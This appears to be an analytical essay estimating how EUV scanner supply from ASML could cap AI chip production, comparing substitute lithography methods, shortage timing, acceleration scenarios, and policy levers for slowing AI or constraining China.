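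The claim about ASML's suppliers combines two obstacles. Patel says many of them do not believe the forecasts of AI demand, so each plans to build less than its customers ask for. A visible takeoff would change their minds quickly, but training mirror polishers and building factories would take just as long.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer who develops AI for chip factories, estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%. A scanner would still take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A wafer would still spend months in the factory, and some faults would still appear only at high volume. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in this account of the obstacles but calls the growth figure a guess.

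That guess is probably too low, because ASML's existing plans would enlarge the world's EUV fleet by about 25% a year through 2028 even without help from such an AI. Wafer output will grow more slowly than the fleet if new nodes use more EUV layers, but newer scanners are faster.

### The case for substitution

Patel's interviewer pointed out that companies have repeatedly found ways around bottlenecks that people said would stop AI computing from growing. For example, when the grid could not supply enough power, they installed gas turbines at their data centres.

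Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested its output. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Physical production would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction time. The result would hardly change if robots and computer chips were ten times more expensive, because they are a small part of total output.

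This calculation is of little use for judging EUV, because the tables record average purchases by whole industries and leave out the fact that only one company can build EUV machines. A shortage of those machines could hold back chip production even if they were a tiny share of the economy. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it. That works for tasks people can learn quickly, but polishing EUV mirrors takes years to learn.

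Binder expects growth during the transition to be slower than his headline figure. He thinks total production will take several years to double at first, and electricity generation about four. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* similarly concludes that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open. An EUV shortage could therefore last several years and still be followed by very fast growth.

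### Why price rules out few methods

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion, and that the three and a half EUV scanners needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of that. The scanners can supply another gigawatt each year, so over five years they cost about $240 million per gigawatt. If lithography cost ten times as much, a gigawatt would cost about 4% more.

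The same reasoning applies to the alternatives:

- **Multipatterning.** At $20,000 each, the 55,000 N3 wafers for a gigawatt cost $1.1 billion. If a DUV-only process could make equivalent chips at 3.9 times the cost, the gigawatt would cost about 6% more.
- **Nanoimprint.** Replacing four EUV layers in the DRAM for a gigawatt takes 680,000 imprints. If each template lasted 50 wafers and cost $10,000, templates would add $136 million, or 0.3%. But inspecting those 13,600 templates would occupy three and a half inspection tools for a year, so 50 gigawatts a year would need more than 170 of them. That is at least six times the estimated world output of such tools.
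- **Electron beams.** Matching three and a half EUV scanners would take nearly 4,000 machines like MAPPER's. At an illustrative $10 million each, they would cost almost as much as the rest of the gigawatt.

Cost therefore rules out direct write but few of the other methods. Low yield matters mainly because every discarded chip has used up time on scarce machines. Electricity is mainly a concern for 7 nm chips, which need at least twice as much power to do the same computing.

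High prices could still bring more supply eventually, but new factories would take years to produce anything. Patel says ASML has never raised prices by more than its scanners improved, so AI companies could offer far more than they pay now. They could also guarantee orders or pay for suppliers' factories in advance, much as Intel, TSMC and Samsung funded ASML's research in 2012.

### How much each method could add

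The model below starts at the beginning of 2027 with about 340 EUV scanners in use. ASML delivers 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and its output then grows by 10% a year. The fleet reaches about 430 scanners after one year, 660 after three, 940 after five and 1,920 after ten. A gigawatt takes 3.3 scanners in the first year, 2.6 in the third and 2.3 from the fifth onwards, as faster machines arrive.

The first row assumes that every scanner is used for AI, so it is an upper bound. For methods that save EUV passes, the added capacity is the passes saved divided by the 2 million needed per gigawatt. All figures are in gigawatts a year of Rubin chips or the same amount of computing.

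| Source of capacity | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EUV scanners on ASML's expected path** | **130** | **250** | **400** | **830** |
| Base dies from 7 nm factories | 0 | 3–10 | 10–20 | 10–30 |
| Large processors split into smaller dies | 0 | 5–15 | 20–40 | 40–90 |
| DRAM layers moved to immersion scanners | 0 | 5–30 | 10–60 | 20–140 |
| DRAM layers made by nanoimprint | 0 | 0–2 | 0–20 | 0–80 |
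| Chinese chips made without EUV | under 1 | 1–4 | 1–8 | 4–20 |
| Chinese EUV scanners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–15 |
| **All alternatives** | **under 1** | **14–61** | **41–148** | **74–375** |

The ranges depend on these assumptions:

- **Older factories.** They make base dies rather than complete processors. Between a tenth and a third of 7 nm capacity does this after three years, and between a third and all of it after ten. No wafer counts twice.
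- **Smaller dies.** A quarter of processors that lack a 7 nm base use them after three years, and half after five. Splitting a large die saves 39% of its EUV passes if 60% of large dies work, but only 17% if 90% do.
- **Immersion.** Chipmakers divert between 13 scanners a year, a tenth of ASML's usual output, and 60, which would require ASML to make more. The first arrive in the second year.
- **Nanoimprint.** At the low end, defects and template wear prevent its use altogether. At the high end, DRAM makers run 50 tools after five years and 200 after ten.
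- **China.** SMIC and others make 20,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month after three years and 100,000 to 500,000 after ten, and find enough memory. At the high end, China also has 100 EUV scanners after ten years, each a third as productive as ASML's.

ASML could plausibly build the extra immersion scanners. It once planned to be able to make 600 DUV machines of all types a year by 2025, according to *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* by SemiAnalysis, though SemiAnalysis doubted it would ship that many.

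The high totals are unlikely because they require every method to succeed. Three-dimensional DRAM is not in the table because it would save the same EUV passes as the methods in the immersion and nanoimprint rows. If all DRAM makers converted to it by 2036, it could free enough EUV capacity for about 350 gigawatts a year and make those methods unnecessary.

The first-year ceiling of 130 gigawatts is probably too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the year to August 2025, enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts at 61,000 N3 and N5 wafers per gigawatt. Even if wafer output grew by 20% a year, it would support less than 90 gigawatts by the end of 2027. More factories will have to open before chipmakers can use all the scanners for AI. TSMC's next 3 nm factory in Taiwan is due to start volume production in the first half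 of 2027, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

### When the shortage would begin

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe and AI, estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026 and that this capacity is growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the world would add 36 gigawatts in 2026, 79 in 2027, 174 in 2028 and 383 in 2029. The EUV ceiling on yearly additions is about 180 gigawatts in 2028 and 250 in 2029, so demand would exceed it in 2029 even if every scanner were used for AI chips.

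AI chips use only part of the scanner fleet's output. Adding 36 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 would take about two fifths of that output if all the chips were Rubin. If AI's share stopped rising at half, AI demand would exceed supply in 2027. Moving wafers from phones and computers to AI is therefore the largest quick source of extra chips, and it needs no new lithography. Patel expects yearly smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to 500 or 600 million by 2027, mainly because AI has made memory expensive.

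The alternatives help less because demand grows so quickly. If demand grows 2.2-fold a year and the EUV ceiling 1.36-fold, raising the ceiling by a quarter postpones the shortage by

ln(1.25) / ln(2.2 / 1.36) = 0.46 years

or between five and six months. Faster growth would shorten the delay. Europe 2031 gives the historical growth rate as 3.4-fold a year. If a takeoff restored that rate in 2027, the world would need about 160 gigawatts that year, more than the ceiling, and the alternatives would not be ready.

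Europe 2031 itself forecasts much slower growth, falling to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV. It expects about 370 gigawatts of AI computing by then. It calculates that the scanners could make enough chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts in total from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 435 gigawatts if half of them made AI chips. The forecast is therefore close to the EUV limit only because other products use much of the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was more optimistic in 2025. It judged that computing could keep growing on trend until 2030, although it listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

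A shortage of scanners would limit how many chips the world makes each year, but the total number in use would keep rising. Better designs would also get more computing from each wafer. Doubling that amount would help more than all the alternatives in the table combined. Much of chip design is done on computers, where AI could speed up the work soonest.

### Three different futures

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time. If AI speeds up only research, better resists and light sources let scanners expose 25% more wafers, and the alternatives arrive a year early. If AI also speeds up construction and testing, ASML's output rises to 150 scanners in the second year, 250 in the third and 600 in the fifth. In that case, the alternatives reach their five-year level in three years and their ten-year level in five.

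| Case | Gigawatts a year after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's expected path, no alternatives | 250 | 400 |
| With the alternatives | 260–310 | 440–550 |
| AI speeds up research only | 340–420 | 550–690 |
| AI speeds up research and physical work | 440–550 | 1,070–1,370 |
| ASML stops deliveries at the start | 60–100 | 45–100 |
| TSMC's factories are lost at the start | up to 180 | up to 320 |

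Even if AI speeds up everything, capacity after three years is only about twice what ASML's expected path provides. New scanners add little at first because hundreds are already at work. By the fifth year, enough extra machines have accumulated to make capacity about three times as high. The Samsung engineer says that ASML going from 65 to more than 200 scanners a year within two years would be a reason to reconsider. Growth in this case is slightly slower, but it still ends most of the shortage within about five years unless demand keeps more than doubling.

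If AI speeds up only research, the shortage could last through the early 2030s. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, compute growth should also slow because companies now have to build data centres and expand chip factories before they can train larger models.

Losing ASML would also remove some of the alternatives, because ASML makes nearly all immersion scanners. The existing EUV fleet could support about 100 gigawatts a year if someone kept it running. If 15% of the scanners failed each year and nobody could repair them, the figure would fall to about 60 after three years and 45 after five. Nanoimprint tools would become much more valuable because Canon makes them, but they could not replace the lost scanners within five years.

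A war over Taiwan would do more immediate damage. TSMC has 56% of the world's EUV scanners, most of the 7 nm factories that could make base dies, and most of the packaging capacity. The loss would be worse than the table shows, because the figures are calculated as if Samsung, Intel and the memory makers could install every new scanner at once. They would need to build factories and spend another year or two improving yields.

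In every case, the shortage would affect some buyers before others, probably starting with makers of cheap phones and computers. AI companies that signed long-term contracts early would keep getting chips at the old price, while those that waited would have to outbid one another. Chinese companies already face a tighter limit because they have no EUV scanners and too little high-bandwidth memory.

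### Scanner supply as a brake on AI

A government that wanted to slow AI might try to restrict scanner deliveries. EUV scanners weigh about 180 tonnes, and only one company sells them, to a handful of chipmakers. The Samsung engineer adds that factory construction and equipment orders are visible years before the chips appear, which gives researchers and governments time to prepare. Binder doubts that countries could agree to stop an automated economy, because someone could build one almost anywhere. His objection is weaker for EUV scanners, because no country can make one alone. Patel notes that ASML makes the light source in San Diego and the mask stage in Connecticut, while the optics and the wafer stage come from Europe.

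Halting ASML's deliveries would take effect slowly, though. If they had all stopped at the start of 2027 but servicing had continued, the ceiling in the model would be a fifth lower after one year and 60% lower after three. Meanwhile, chipmakers could give AI all the EUV capacity that now goes to phones and computers, so AI chip output might still more than double. A government would therefore also have to control who receives the wafers. Restricting maintenance would work faster, but it would also harm the supply of every other advanced chip. Neither measure would stop AI companies from improving their software, which might happen very quickly if AI could do its own research.

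### Scanner supply as a lever on China

Supporters of export controls can point to how long replacement takes. AI Futures Project estimates from ASML's history that Chinese immersion scanners will be in commercial use for 7 nm chips in the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV scanners in the late 2030s. If a takeoff came before then, China would enter it with a small fraction of the computing available to the United States and its allies. Small leads could also grow. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier has four times the production.

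Critics, including ASML's finance chief, reply that export controls help China catch up, and a takeoff could strengthen their argument. AI Futures Project thinks ASML would struggle to keep its secrets from a determined state-backed hacking campaign. AI that finds software flaws would make theft easier, and AI that writes scanner software or plans experiments would help China use what it stole.

The effect of export controls therefore depends largely on when a takeoff happens. Patel thinks the United States benefits if AI advances quickly and earns enough to pay for more and more computing, while slower progress would give China time to build a complete supply chain of its own. If AI Futures Project's dates are right, controls imposed now would matter most for a takeoff before about 2035. If a takeoff comes later, they might leave China with a stronger scanner industry and the United States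 with less influence over it.

Restricting the supply of scanners also limits new factories more than existing ones, because the immersion scanners already in China will keep making chips as long as someone can maintain them. In a takeoff, even a few gigawatts' worth of computing might be enough for important research or military work. A government could therefore hold China's share of world computing to a few per cent and still not prevent the uses it fears most.
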